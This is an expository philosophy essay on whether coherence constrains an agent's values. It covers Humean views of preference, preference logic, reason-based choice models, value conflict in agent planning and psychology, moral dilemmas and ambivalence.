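# Whether coherence constrains which value systems an agent can hold

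## What would it mean for coherence to limit what an agent can value?

A value system is a set of values and the relations among them, such as priority, support and conflict, that guide what an agent does. An agent is anything that acts on aims of its own, usually a person and sometimes a group. Most people expect the parts of a value system to fit together to some degree, which philosophers call coherence. Philosophers disagree about how much coherence restricts what an agent can value. Perhaps an agent could value anything, however strange or cruel, as long as the rest of its outlook matched. Or perhaps some aims, once the agent thinks them through, conflict with something that no agent can give up.

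Much of moral philosophy depends on whether coherence limits what an agent can value. If cruelty always involves some incoherence, a critic could in principle show a cruel person the mistake using only what that person already accepts. Otherwise the critic has to appeal to something else, such as facts about what is worth wanting. The question comes up in ethics, in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true) and in decision theory (the formal study of choice).

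### Values and preferences

Suppose Ruth values honesty, kindness and privacy. A friend has told her in confidence that his marriage is ending, and a colleague asks her how the couple are getting on. Honesty counts in favour of telling the colleague, but it conflicts with privacy, which counts against it. Kindness supports privacy here, because gossip would hurt the friend. If Ruth thinks that other people's secrets matter more than her own candour, she gives privacy priority over honesty. Someone who holds the same three values but gives honesty priority over privacy has a different value system, and might tell the colleague everything.

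Psychologists use the notion similarly. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes a person's values as an ordered system of priorities that guides action through trade-offs among the values relevant to a situation. He writes that people seldom notice these trade-offs, but become aware of their values when an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish, as Ruth's choice does at lunch. Schwartz also observes that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times, and nothing described so far makes Ruth incoherent.

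One reason is that her values are pro tanto (Latin for "to that extent"), meaning that each counts in favour of an option but other considerations can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives a starker case: an innocent person's right to life presumably outweighs the good of saving two strangers but not the good of saving a billion people, though it still counts for something in the second case.

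A person can want something without placing even a pro tanto value on it. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, imagines a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One thinks there is something to be said for sex but more to be said for celibacy, so for him abstaining is a real loss. The other regards his sexual inclinations as the devil's work and thinks he loses nothing. Only the first man places a pro tanto value on what he gives up. Watson uses "valuational system" for the considerations that, together with a person's factual beliefs, yield that person's judgements about what to do all things considered. He allows that this system may contain conflicts the person cannot resolve.

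A preference ranks one option above another, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective, in that they belong to a particular agent, and as comparative, whereas "good" or "desired" can apply to one item on its own. Philosophers usually take the meaning of "prefer" to rule out preferring A to B and also B to A. Pro tanto values have no such restriction, so Ruth can see something in favour of telling and something in favour of keeping quiet without being confused.

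### Consistency and coherence

A set of propositions, principles or rules is consistent if it contains no contradiction. Coherence is a broader notion that applies to an agent's attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions and preferences. Suppose Ruth believes that she ought to keep a secret but does not intend to keep it. She has not contradicted herself, since her belief may be true whatever she intends, but philosophers commonly count her as incoherent. Worsnip lists this failing in *What is (in)coherence?*, along with believing contradictory propositions and intending an end without intending the means. He leaves open whether any given combination on such a list really is incoherent.

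Beliefs may also be inconsistent without being incoherent. For example, an author might stand by every claim in a book but concede in the preface that at least one of them must be false. Those beliefs are inconsistent, but it is much less clear whether the author is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) reports an ongoing dispute about whether the beliefs are even incoherent.

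Preferences can also fail to cohere. Ruth has three options at lunch: she can tell the truth, decline to answer, or say that the couple are fine. She would rather decline than lie, because she hates lying to a colleague's face. She would rather lie than tell the truth, because telling the truth would betray her friend. But she would rather tell the truth than decline, because her silence would be rude and would give the secret away anyway. Each preference looks reasonable, but together they form a cycle, which violates transitivity, the condition that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

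### Hume's scratched finger

The best-known statement of the view that reason does not constrain our aims comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" for him to prefer the whole world's destruction to a scratch on his finger. He added that it would be no more contrary to reason for him to choose his own ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease, or to prefer what he himself acknowledges to be his lesser good. The example of the stranger rules out reading the remark as a defence of selfishness, because it extends Hume's claim to absurd self-sacrifice as well as monstrous indifference.

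Hume's argument depends on his view of desires. He thought that a belief represents the world, and is false if the world is otherwise, while a passion (his word for desires and emotions alike) represents nothing. On his view, being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. He took contradiction to be a mismatch between an idea and the thing it copies, so he concluded that a passion, which copies nothing, cannot contradict truth or reason.

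Hume did allow two senses in which people call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when a man fears a burglar who isn't there. Or the person acting on it may misjudge cause and effect and choose means that won't bring about what he wants. Hume thought that even then the fault strictly lies in the judgement, and that the passion gives way once the person sees the error. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent stops longing for it once he is convinced that it doesn't.

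All these examples concern one preference at a time. Hume's followers disagree about whether a set of preferences can be faulty when no single preference in it is. Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), uses "Humean" for anyone who believes that no preference can be irrational. The extreme Humean adds no further requirement, and so accepts any pattern of preferences. The moderate Humean also believes that a person cannot rationally hold certain preferences together.

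On Broome's account, moderates recognise two types of constraint. One connects means with ends. If Ruth prefers the result of declining to the result of lying, and has no preference between the two acts in themselves, it is irrational for her to prefer lying. Broome credits Hume with recognising this connection, although Hume's remarks on insufficient means suggest that he would have blamed a judgement rather than the preference. The other type requires preferences to fit with one another. Transitivity is the standard example, and moderates generally take the rest from the axioms of decision theory.

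Extreme and moderate Humeans disagree about Ruth's circle. The extreme Humean finds nothing wrong with it, while the moderate thinks she has to revise at least one of the three preferences but has no view about which. Neither objects to a person who would let the world end to save a finger from a scratch, though the moderate requires that this person's other preferences be consistent with that one. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, also describes an anti-Humean position, on which some preferences are irrational even in isolation. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable, because the moderate must either become extreme or stop being a Humean.

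### Three questions in the word "can"

The question of what an agent "can" value has at least three meanings, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different questions.

The question may be psychological: can a mind contain an incoherent set of values? It seems a real person could have preferences like Ruth's circle, especially if they never put the three comparisons side by side. Worsnip accepts that people hold incoherent attitudes, but argues that they find it hard to keep doing so under full transparency, when they consciously know which of the relevant attitudes they have. His example is someone who announces that she intends to tell a friend about a partner's infidelity, that the only way to do it is to phone today, and that she has no intention of phoning. Her listeners would think she was joking. If she had merely avoided thinking about the plan and the phone call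 together, they would find her lapse familiar.

"Cannot" may instead concern rationality. A person can hold incoherent values, just as they can make a mistake in arithmetic, and the question is whether they can hold such values without being at fault. A moderate Humean who says that Ruth cannot have all three preferences means that she cannot have them without being at fault. How serious the fault would be is a separate matter. Worsnip points out that Victorian etiquette had genuine requirements, which people could be right or wrong about, even though nobody necessarily had a reason to obey them. The requirements of coherence are presumably not conventions like those, but Worsnip takes no firm stand on whether people always have a reason to satisfy them.

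On the remaining reading, the question is whether coherence excludes any particular aim, whatever else the agent wants. That would be a much stronger limit. Ruth can escape her circle by giving up any one of the three preferences, so the ban on circles doesn't exclude any of them individually. Coherence excludes an aim only if no coherent set of attitudes contains it. This could be because the aim is incoherent by itself, as Broome has suggested a single belief of the form "p and not-p" is, or because it clashes with every way of filling in the rest of the agent's outlook. A philosopher who hopes to show that cruelty is incoherent has to establish one or the other, and finding cruel people whose values happen to conflict is not enough.

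### Structural and substantive constraints

The difference between excluding a pattern and excluding an aim reflects a more general distinction between structural and substantive constraints. A structural constraint limits how an agent may combine attitudes, whatever they are about, while a substantive constraint limits what an attitude may be about. Transitivity is structural because it applies in the same way to any options A, B and C, whether they are desserts or catastrophes. A rule against wanting other people to suffer for its own sake would be substantive. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip use "coherence" as an everyday name for structural rationality and "reasonableness" for substantive rationality, and they defend the view that the distinction is deep.

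The two kinds of criticism require different evidence. When we call a man irrational for staking his life savings on a horse race, we normally mean that he has strong reasons against the bet, and he may have them even if none of his attitudes clash. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on structural rationality, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will reject the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist the second, but they can agree, without knowing anything about Ravi's circumstances or evidence, that he should not hold both.

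Some criticisms of combinations of attitudes are substantive, so concerning a combination is not enough to make a criticism structural. For example, intending to go to a job interview tomorrow and intending to wear swim shorts tomorrow may be a poor combination even if each intention is fine alone. This criticism is substantive because it depends on facts about interviews and shorts.

An example that the encyclopedia adapts from Stephen Darwall shows why philosophers separated coherence from reasons. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but she does not intend to use one. Darwall held that Jo violates a requirement to make her attitudes cohere, and that nothing follows about what she has reason to do. If her mistake were instead that she ignored a reason, her murderous end would seem to give her a strong reason to use the cleaver.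 On what philosophers call the wide-scope reading of coherence requirements, she could satisfy this one equally well by abandoning the murder. Defenders of the narrow-scope reading think that, given her end and her belief about the means, she is required to intend the means.

### The main answers

The extreme Humean holds that no pattern of preferences is irrational, so coherence excludes nothing. The moderate Humean holds that coherence excludes some patterns of preferences but no individual aim, so a Caligula who wanted above all to make others suffer could be perfectly coherent. Other philosophers argue that coherence also excludes some individual aims, because they conflict with commitments that no agent can avoid.

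An anti-Humean need not give this last answer. Someone who thinks it irrational to prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger may explain the irrationality by the reasons against that preference, without appealing to coherence. A more ambitious project is to derive substantive conclusions from structural requirements. Michael Smith and Julia Markovits, for instance, hold roughly that a person has a reason to do whatever she would be motivated to do if she corrected all the structural irrationality in her attitudes. On this account, if everyone has a reason not to be cruel, then that correction must give everyone a motive to avoid cruelty, even people who start without one.

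According to Strandberg, the received view in metaethics is that if rationality works roughly as Humeans think, there are no moral reasons independent of what people actually desire. Strandberg rejects this inference. He distinguishes the process of deliberation, which starts from an agent's actual desires, from the rational principle the agent uses in deliberating, and argues that a Humean theory that respects this distinction leaves room for objective moral reasons.

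## How can a value system be described as a structure of relations?

Judging whether a value system is coherent requires a description of its parts and the relations among them. Logicians, decision theorists, computer scientists and psychologists have developed such descriptions, but they disagree about what counts as an inconsistency, so a combination of values that one description rules out can be ordinary in another.

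### Preference logic

Preference logic studies which statements about an agent's preferences follow from which others. The philosophers Sören Halldén and Georg Henrik von Wright published the first complete systems, in 1957 and 1963. In both systems, preferences are between states of affairs, such as a secret staying safe or a colleague feeling snubbed. Letters such as p and q stand for these states, ¬p means that p does not hold, p ∧ q means that both hold, and p > q means that the agent prefers p to q. Most of the argument relies on four principles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025). Halldén used the first three, and von Wright added the last.

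| Principle | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Someone who prefers p to q does not prefer q to p. | If p > q, then ¬(q > p) |
| Transitivity | Someone who prefers p to q and q to r prefers p to r. | If p > q and q > r, then p > r |
| Expansion | Preferring p to q is the same as preferring p without q to q without p. | p > q if and only if (p ∧ ¬q) > (q ∧ ¬p) |
| Amplification | Preferring p to q means preferring it whether or not some further state r holds. | p > q if and only if (p ∧ r) > (q ∧ r) and (p ∧ ¬r) > (q ∧ ¬r) |

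A woman who says that she would rather have a dog than a cat may mean one of two things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences points out. She may mean that having a dog and no cat is better than having a cat and no dog. Or, if she already owns a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well. Expansion adopts the first reading. Von Wright arrived at it by asking which changes an agent would welcome. Whichever animals the woman starts with, she compares having only a dog with having only a cat. If she has both, she would rather lose the cat. If she has only the dog, she wouldn't exchange it for a cat, and if she has only the cat, she would like to exchange it for a dog. If she has neither, she would rather get a dog.

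Amplification is more demanding, because it requires a preference to hold whatever else is true. By this principle, someone who wants milk in her tea except when there is lemon in it does not prefer milk to no milk. The further state r has to be one that p and q don't mention. Otherwise we could substitute p for r, and the principle would require the agent to prefer the impossible state p ∧ ¬p to q ∧ ¬p.

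Another principle, contraposition, holds that if p > q, then ¬q > ¬p. It follows from expansion if logically equivalent descriptions can replace one another, because preferring p to q and preferring ¬q to ¬p are then both equivalent to preferring p ∧ ¬q to q ∧ ¬p.

Halldén's system implies that an agent who is indifferent about p and indifferent about q cannot prefer p to q. Being indifferent about p means regarding p and ¬p as equally good. For example, if Ruth doesn't care whether the table at lunch is round (p) and doesn't care whether the walls are green (q), the system implies that she cannot prefer a round table to green walls.

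1. Her preference is p > q, so by contraposition ¬q > ¬p.
2. She regards q and ¬q as equally good, so ¬q can replace q in her original preference. This gives p > ¬q.
3. She also regards p and ¬p as equally good, so p can replace ¬p in the result of step 1. This gives ¬q > p.
4. The results of steps 2 and 3 together violate asymmetry.

The proof depends on what indifference means. Halldén distinguished a positive sense, in which two states are equally good if they compare in the same way with everything else, from a negative sense, in which the agent merely prefers neither. The replacements in steps 2 and 3 are valid when the states are equally good, but not when the agent cannot compare them. For example, someone may not know whether having children would be better than not having them, or whether emigrating would be better than staying, and still know that she would rather have children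 than emigrate. In the system that uses the negative sense, Halldén excluded such cases by assuming completeness, a disputed axiom of decision theory.

A second theorem uses von Wright's principles to show that an agent who wants p and wants q not to happen must prefer p to q. If Ruth wants her friend's secret to stay safe (p) and wants her colleague not to feel snubbed (¬q), she must prefer the secret staying safe to her colleague feeling snubbed.

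1. Ruth's two wants are p > ¬p and ¬q > q.
2. Amplifying the first want by q gives (p ∧ q) > (¬p ∧ q). If the colleague is going to feel snubbed anyway, Ruth would still like the secret to be safe.
3. Amplifying the second want by p gives (p ∧ ¬q) > (p ∧ q). If the secret is safe anyway, she would still like the colleague not to feel snubbed.
4. By transitivity, (p ∧ ¬q) > (¬p ∧ q).
5. By expansion, p > q.

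This result only ranks the outcome in which Ruth gets both things above the outcome in which she gets neither. At lunch, she may have to choose between keeping the secret but snubbing her colleague (p ∧ q) and betraying the secret but keeping her colleague content (¬p ∧ ¬q). Von Wright's principles don't rank those two outcomes, so two people who weigh discretion and courtesy in opposite ways can both satisfy every principle.

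Even the basic principles are open to dispute. In 1966 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa gave a well-known counterexample to contraposition. They held that the existence of happy egrets is better than the existence of stones, since happy egrets are good and stones are neither good nor bad. By contraposition, the absence of stones would then be better than the absence of happy egrets. Chisholm and Sosa denied this because they thought both absences were neutral.

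In the 1960s Nicholas Rescher proposed models that give each state a number for its goodness and give its negation the opposite number. If happy egrets score 1, their absence scores −1, while stones and their absence both score 0. Contraposition cannot fail in these models. Chisholm and Sosa would score the absence of happy egrets at 0, which makes contraposition fail. A defender of von Wright can reply that we should compare a world with happy egrets and no stones to a world with stones and no happy egrets, and that the first is plainly better. In that case the two sides are probably comparing different things, since Chisholm and Sosa assess each state by itself, whereas von Wright asks which exchange an agent would welcome.

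The egret example removes a step from the proof of the theorem about indifference, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because nobody in the example is indifferent about the egrets. Since contraposition follows from expansion, anyone who accepts the counterexample also has to give up expansion or stop treating logically equivalent descriptions as interchangeable. The logician Dirk van Dalen studied a system without that last assumption, though he called its models "irrational".

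More recent logicians usually begin with a ranking of complete possible worlds and derive preferences between states from it in one of several ways. On a strict definition, someone prefers picnics to the cinema only if every world with a picnic is better than every world with a trip to the cinema. On a looser one, it is enough that for every cinema world there is some better picnic world. A man who says he prefers picnics to the cinema, but the cinema to a picnic in the rain, contradicts himself on the strict definition but not on the looser one, because he can still rank a picnic in the sun above any trip to the cinema.

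In preference logic, a description of someone's preferences is inconsistent if combining it with the logic's principles leads to a contradiction. Which descriptions are inconsistent depends on which principles one accepts and how one interprets "prefers".

### Preferences built from reasons

Halldén and von Wright mostly took preferences as given, but von Wright also distinguished preferences that rest on a reason from those that don't. For example, one person might prefer claret to hock because it is better for her health, while another simply likes the taste. Later logicians modelled preferences that rest on reasons in two layers, with reasons, values or priorities in the lower layer and the resulting preferences in the upper layer.

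In models by Fenrong Liu and Dick de Jongh, the lower layer is a list of properties in order of importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who is buying a house and cares first about cost, then quality, then neighbourhood. Each property matters only if the houses tie on every property above it. If two houses are both within her budget and both of poor quality, she prefers the one in the better neighbourhood. She would also choose an affordable but shabby house in a bad area over an excellent house in a good area that is slightly over her budget. Her priorities can conflict over a pair of houses without making her preferences incoherent, because the higher priority always prevails. However, several advantages lower on the list can never outweigh one higher up.

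The economist Franz Dietrich and the philosopher Christian List proposed a more flexible model. An agent attends to some properties of the options and ignores others, and a "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) illustrates the idea with four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or not sweet and healthy or not healthy. The agent's weighing relation puts sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. This relation produces a different ranking of the cakes for each set of properties the agent attends to.

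| Properties the agent attends to | Ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | sweet and healthy > healthy only > sweet only > neither |
| Sweetness | both sweet cakes > both unsweet cakes |
| Health | both healthy cakes > both unhealthy cakes |
| Neither | all four equal |

When the agent thinks only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake to the healthy, unsweet one. When she also thinks about health, she reverses this preference. If we recorded both preferences without noting what she was attending to, she would seem to violate asymmetry. In Dietrich and List's model she is coherent throughout, because her weighing relation hasn't changed.

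Dietrich and List (2013) prove in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* that a single weighing relation can represent an agent's preferences in this way if and only if the agent satisfies two axioms. (The proof also needs an assumption about which sets of reasons can motivate the agent.) The first axiom requires indifference between options that share the same motivating reasons. The second requires the preference between two options to stay the same when the agent acquires new reasons that are true of neither option. For example, beginning to care whether Bordeaux is on the menu should not affect a diner's preference between two restaurants that serve no wine.

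Dietrich and List consider an apparent exception to the axiom. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. He then starts caring about Bordeaux, which makes his attitude to food more refined, and he comes to prefer the vegan restaurant. They reply that he has also acquired a second reason, the sophistication of the food, which applies to one of the restaurants. The reply is plausible here, but if we may always add a hidden reason, no behaviour could violate the axiom. Dietrich and List accept that the model needs further assumptions to make predictions. For instance, if an agent never attends to more than three properties at once, no ranking can have more than eight levels.

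The two layers can also differ in structure, since transitive preferences can rest on values that are not transitive. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, a buyer chooses among three cars. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and green, and the Hybrid is big and green. When the buyer thinks only about speed and size, speed counts for more. Between size and greenness, size counts for more, and between speed and greenness, greenness does. The weighing relation therefore forms a cycle, although the buyer's preferences among the cars are transitive in every state of attention. Dietrich and List trace the cycle to the absence of cars with just one of the three features. If such cars were on the market, a buyer who attended to all three features would have to rank them transitively, and the cycle could not arise.

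In a simple case, each reason has a fixed weight and the agent adds the weights up. Weights of 2 for health and 1 for sweetness reproduce the ranking of the cakes, but so do weights of 10 and 1. Dietrich and List connect this case with pro tanto reasons, since a reason with a fixed weight always counts for an option or always counts against it. Their general model also permits reasons whose effect depends on which other reasons are present. For example, a person might like sweetness in a cake only if the cake is also healthy.

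As with pro tanto values, reasons can conflict in this model without being inconsistent, even if no option could satisfy them all. Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Preference Based on Reasons*, treat conflict similarly by giving each reason its own scale. A householder may prefer to install a fire alarm for safety and prefer not to install it because of its cost. Asymmetry applies to each scale separately, so these two preferences don't contradict each other. The householder still needs an overall preference, which may be incoherent even if each scale is coherent. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining separate rankings satisfies four plausible conditions and always yields a complete and transitive overall ranking.

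The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, doubts that the properties an agent attends to are always the agent's reasons. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which you attend only to the colour of the cup would predict your choice but get your reason wrong. Schwarz suggests we could define the relevant properties as your reasons, but then the model no longer explains what a reason is. He also notes that rain is a reason to carry an umbrella even for someone who cares only about staying warm and dry. The model represents what ultimately matters to an agent but leaves out facts, such as the rain, that bear on how to get it.

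The model also leaves the content of a value system open. Dietrich and List imagine a policy maker who favours invading an oil-producing country because the only property that motivates him is the prospect of cheap oil. His preference can satisfy both axioms. To criticise it within their framework, we would have to add a substantive constraint on which properties ought to motivate him or how much weight he ought to give them.

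### Actions that promote or demote values

*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022), a computer science paper on artificial agents that plan their actions, defines a value system as a finite set of values ranked by importance. Any two values can be compared, and they may tie. The paper combines the value system with a transition system, a map of the states the world can be in and the actions that lead from one state to another. Labels on the map show which values an action promotes or demotes.

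Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. It ranks safety above staying in good condition, and good condition above privacy. A short cut through a neighbour's garden demotes privacy. The ordinary path promotes privacy, but the robot must cross a road. Crossing away from the crosswalk demotes safety. Using the crosswalk promotes safety, but the robot has to step through water, which may damage it. Luo and colleagues treat each promoted value as an argument for a route and each demoted value as an argument against it. An argument defeats a rival unless the rival is based on a more important value. The argument from safety therefore defeats the argument from good condition, and the robot uses the crosswalk and steps through the water.

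In this model, the conflict between safety and good condition comes from the map rather than the value system. If someone drained the puddle, the conflict would disappear, but the robot's values would not change. A plan can even promote a value at one step and demote it at another without contradiction, because the labels describe separate steps.

Some values might conflict whatever the circumstances. In *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) try to define such cases. They assign each value a level that rises when an action promotes the value and falls when an action goes against it. Two values conflict over an action in a particular state if the action raises one and lowers the other. For example, buying a flimsy plastic table for $100 instead of a sturdy wooden one for $200 promotes frugality but goes against quality. If the shop offers the wooden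 table at half price, buying it promotes both.

Two values are inherently conflicting if this opposition holds for every action in every state, except where the action affects neither value. Chhogyal and colleagues give a small example with four values, two actions and two states.

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| First action | a rises; b, c and d fall | a and c fall; b and d rise |
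| Second action | c falls; d rises | d falls |

Values a and b inherently conflict, because one rises whenever the other falls and the second action affects neither. Values a and c conflict in the first state but fall together in the second. Values a and d move in opposite directions under the first action, but the second action changes d and not a, so these two values do not inherently conflict.

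So if two values both inherently conflict with a third, they always rise and fall together. Chhogyal and colleagues propose treating such a pair as a single value, so that no value has more than one opposite. They call a set of values inconsistent if it contains a value and its opposite. Values aren't propositions, so they can't contradict each other in the logical sense. The nearest equivalent is that no possible action could advance both a value and its opposite.

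The definition depends heavily on which actions and states the model includes. If it included only the purchase of the plastic table at full price, frugality and quality would count as inherently conflicting, and adding the discount would remove the inconsistency. Chhogyal and colleagues give support for a free market and support for a regulated economy as a real example of inherent conflict, because any action that promotes one goes against the other. Antitrust law is a difficult case for this claim, since it regulates firms to keep markets competitive. Chhogyal and colleagues concede that many values have no natural opposite. One could invent "unhealthy lifestyle" as the opposite of "healthy lifestyle", but they doubt that anyone would hold it.

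Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, attach values to outcomes instead of actions. Their agent sets a standard for each value and accepts an outcome if it falls short of none of them. Someone who cares a great deal about the taste of coffee rejects a poor cup that a less particular drinker would accept. Wyner and colleagues require each state of the world to be consistent, but not the set of outcomes an agent finds acceptable, so an agent may accept two outcomes that cannot both occur, such as spending the same week in Oslo and in Rome.

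Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) use a simpler definition in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, where a set of values is inconsistent if it contains any two opposing values. They give benevolence and power as an example of conflicting values, and conformity and security as compatible ones. They acknowledge that a pair may conflict in one context and not in another, but set this complication aside. If benevolence and power were opposing values in this sense, anyone who held both would have an inconsistent value set, but the psychological theory the example comes from doesn't support so strong a conclusion.

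### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a theory of ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motivations and values on opposite sides tend to have conflicting ones. Openness to change, which includes freedom and daring, lies opposite conservation, which includes obedience and national security. Self-enhancement, which includes ambition and wealth, lies opposite self-transcendence, which includes social justice and protecting the environment.

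Schwartz tested the theory in *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992) with samples from twenty countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students. Participants rated 56 items, such as equality and social power, for their importance as guiding principles in life. Schwartz then plotted the items on a plane, placing two items closer together the more strongly their ratings correlated across people. The items formed regions in roughly the circular order he had predicted, with some variation between samples.

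In 2022 Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch published a much larger test, with 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Respondents read short descriptions of people with various aims and judged how similar each person was to themselves. The questionnaire divides the circle into nineteen narrower values. Across the groups taken together, these values appeared in exactly the order the theory predicts.

The pattern is statistical, so people who give power unusually high priority are less likely than others to give universalism high priority, but some may still do so. Schwartz attributes the pattern to conflicting motivations, since acting on one value tends to have consequences that go against the values opposite it on the circle. For example, someone busy seeking status often has less time and sympathy for other people's needs.

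A tendency of this kind is much weaker than an inherent conflict. A surgeon might want to be the most eminent in her field and also care deeply about her patients. This combination of achievement and benevolence may be uncommon, but a single successful operation can serve both. On Chhogyal and colleagues' definition, one such action shows that the two values do not inherently conflict, even though she will sometimes have to choose between them, for example between attending a conference and treating a patient. Her values wouldn't be contradictory even if no survey respondent had shared her priorities, because the surveys are evidence only about what people tend to want.

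## Can an agent hold values that conflict with or contradict each other?

A surgeon who has to choose between a conference and a patient has values that conflict but don't contradict each other. Conflicting obligations can look more like a contradiction. If someone ought to do each of two things but can't do both, it may seem that one of the two "oughts" must be false, just as one of two incompatible beliefs must be.

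### Conflicting obligations

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected that conclusion in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). He argued that a conflict between obligations is more like a conflict between desires than a conflict between beliefs. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true has a reason to drop one, and once she decides which is false, she no longer believes it. But she can act against a desire and still have it, often as regret for what she gave up. Williams thought that an obligation can likewise remain after someone acts against it. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail. Even if Agamemnon was right to think he acted for the best, he could also think, without confusion, that he had done something he ought not to have done.

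The following dilemma shows which assumptions turn a conflict into a contradiction. Suppose Ruth has promised a friend to keep a secret about his marriage, and years ago she promised a colleague to answer any direct question truthfully. The colleague now asks her whether the friend's marriage is ending.

1. Ruth ought to keep the secret.
2. Ruth ought to answer truthfully.
3. She cannot do both.
4. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both of them together.
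5. So, from 1, 2 and 4, she ought to keep the secret and answer truthfully.
6. If she ought to do something, she can do it. So, from 3, it is not the case that she ought to do both.

Lines 1 to 3 do not contradict each other. The contradiction between lines 5 and 6 depends on the principle in line 4, which philosophers call agglomeration, and the principle in line 6 that "ought" implies "can". Williams rejected agglomeration, pointing out that Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both, and that each of two actions may be sensible when doing both would not be. Someone who accepts agglomeration can avoid the contradiction by denying that "ought" implies "can", or by saying that one of the promises no longer binds Ruth. If the obligations are only pro tanto, agglomeration has little appeal, since considerations that favour each act need not favour doing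 both.

In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all the circumstances of that world. She illustrated this with a card game in which two players each turn up a card. Black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones, so the rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two. But the deck might be ordered so that no such pair comes up, and then the players could finish the game without breaking either rule. The rules are therefore consistent, although most shuffles will produce a conflict.

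Ruth's two promises pass the same test. In a world where her colleague never asks about the marriage, she can keep both. Her predicament comes from line 3, which is a fact about one lunch. Marcus thought that such predicaments are real, that both obligations remain in force, and that this gives people a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that these conflicts seldom arise. Ruth, for example, could have been more careful about promising to answer every question.

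Marcus's test is easy to pass. "Repay every loan" and "never repay a loan" are consistent by her definition, because people could obey both in a world where nobody borrows. But anyone who borrows will break one of them. So a value system can be consistent in Marcus's sense and still give poor guidance in the actual world.

### Ambivalence

Ruth may eventually decide which promise matters more. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, defend people who don't make such decisions. On their definition, someone is ambivalent about an outcome if she wants it, also wants it not to happen, and judges neither alternative better. A recovering addict may crave drugs but judge it best not to take them, so he isn't ambivalent, even though his desires conflict. Someone can remain ambivalent even after acting. A person who tosses a coin to decide whether to eat a cream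 éclair may still have no view about which choice was better.

Feldman and Hazlett's main example is someone deciding whether to have a child. She is curious about what the child would be like and wants to care for someone from the beginning of their life. She also wants to keep her freedom and worries that the child might be miserable. Feldman and Hazlett argue that having the child would be good in some respects and not having the child would be good in others. They hold that it is fitting to desire something if and only if it is good, so it is fitting for her to desire both to have the child and not to have the child. If she had only one of these desires, she would be overlooking what is good about the other option.

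They describe this by saying that the good, unlike the true, is inconsistent. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because they mean pro tanto goodness. They accept that having the child and not having it cannot both be best. They also accept that no proposition is both true and false, so they do not extend their defence to contradictory beliefs.

The link between fitting desire and goodness is the part of the argument that is easiest to dispute. A Humean who thinks desires represent nothing has no reason to accept it. Feldman and Hazlett have a weaker argument that assumes less. If both options seem good to the woman, it is at least reasonable for her to want both.

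It may also be reasonable for her not to settle the matter. The two options might be equally good, or their values might not be comparable. The question might be too complicated for anyone to answer with the information she has. Or having the child might change what she cares about, leaving no stable set of values by which to judge. She satisfies completeness if she is indifferent between equally good options, but she violates it if she cannot compare them, so anyone who treats completeness as a requirement of rationality has to reject this part of the defence.

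Some apparent conflicts of desire may not be conflicts. Feldman and Hazlett discuss a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, who would enjoy wine with dinner but has logic exercises to mark afterwards and decides to go without. Jackson proposed that he ranks marking the exercises first, drinking the wine second, and doing neither last. His "desire for the wine" is his preference for drinking over doing neither, which is compatible with preferring marking to both. Feldman and Hazlett reply that this analysis fits someone who has made up his mind, but not the person they want to defend, who has no ranking between marking and drinking.

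Harry Frankfurt thought that an ambivalent person should try to become wholehearted, which means no longer identifying with one of the competing desires. Feldman and Hazlett describe someone committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line. If she disowned either commitment, she would betray part of who she is, and the disowned desire might keep troubling her as an alien impulse. This is a good reason not to force wholeheartedness on everyone, but a weaker defence of remaining ambivalent for years, since a woman who never decides whether to have children will eventually be too old to bear them.

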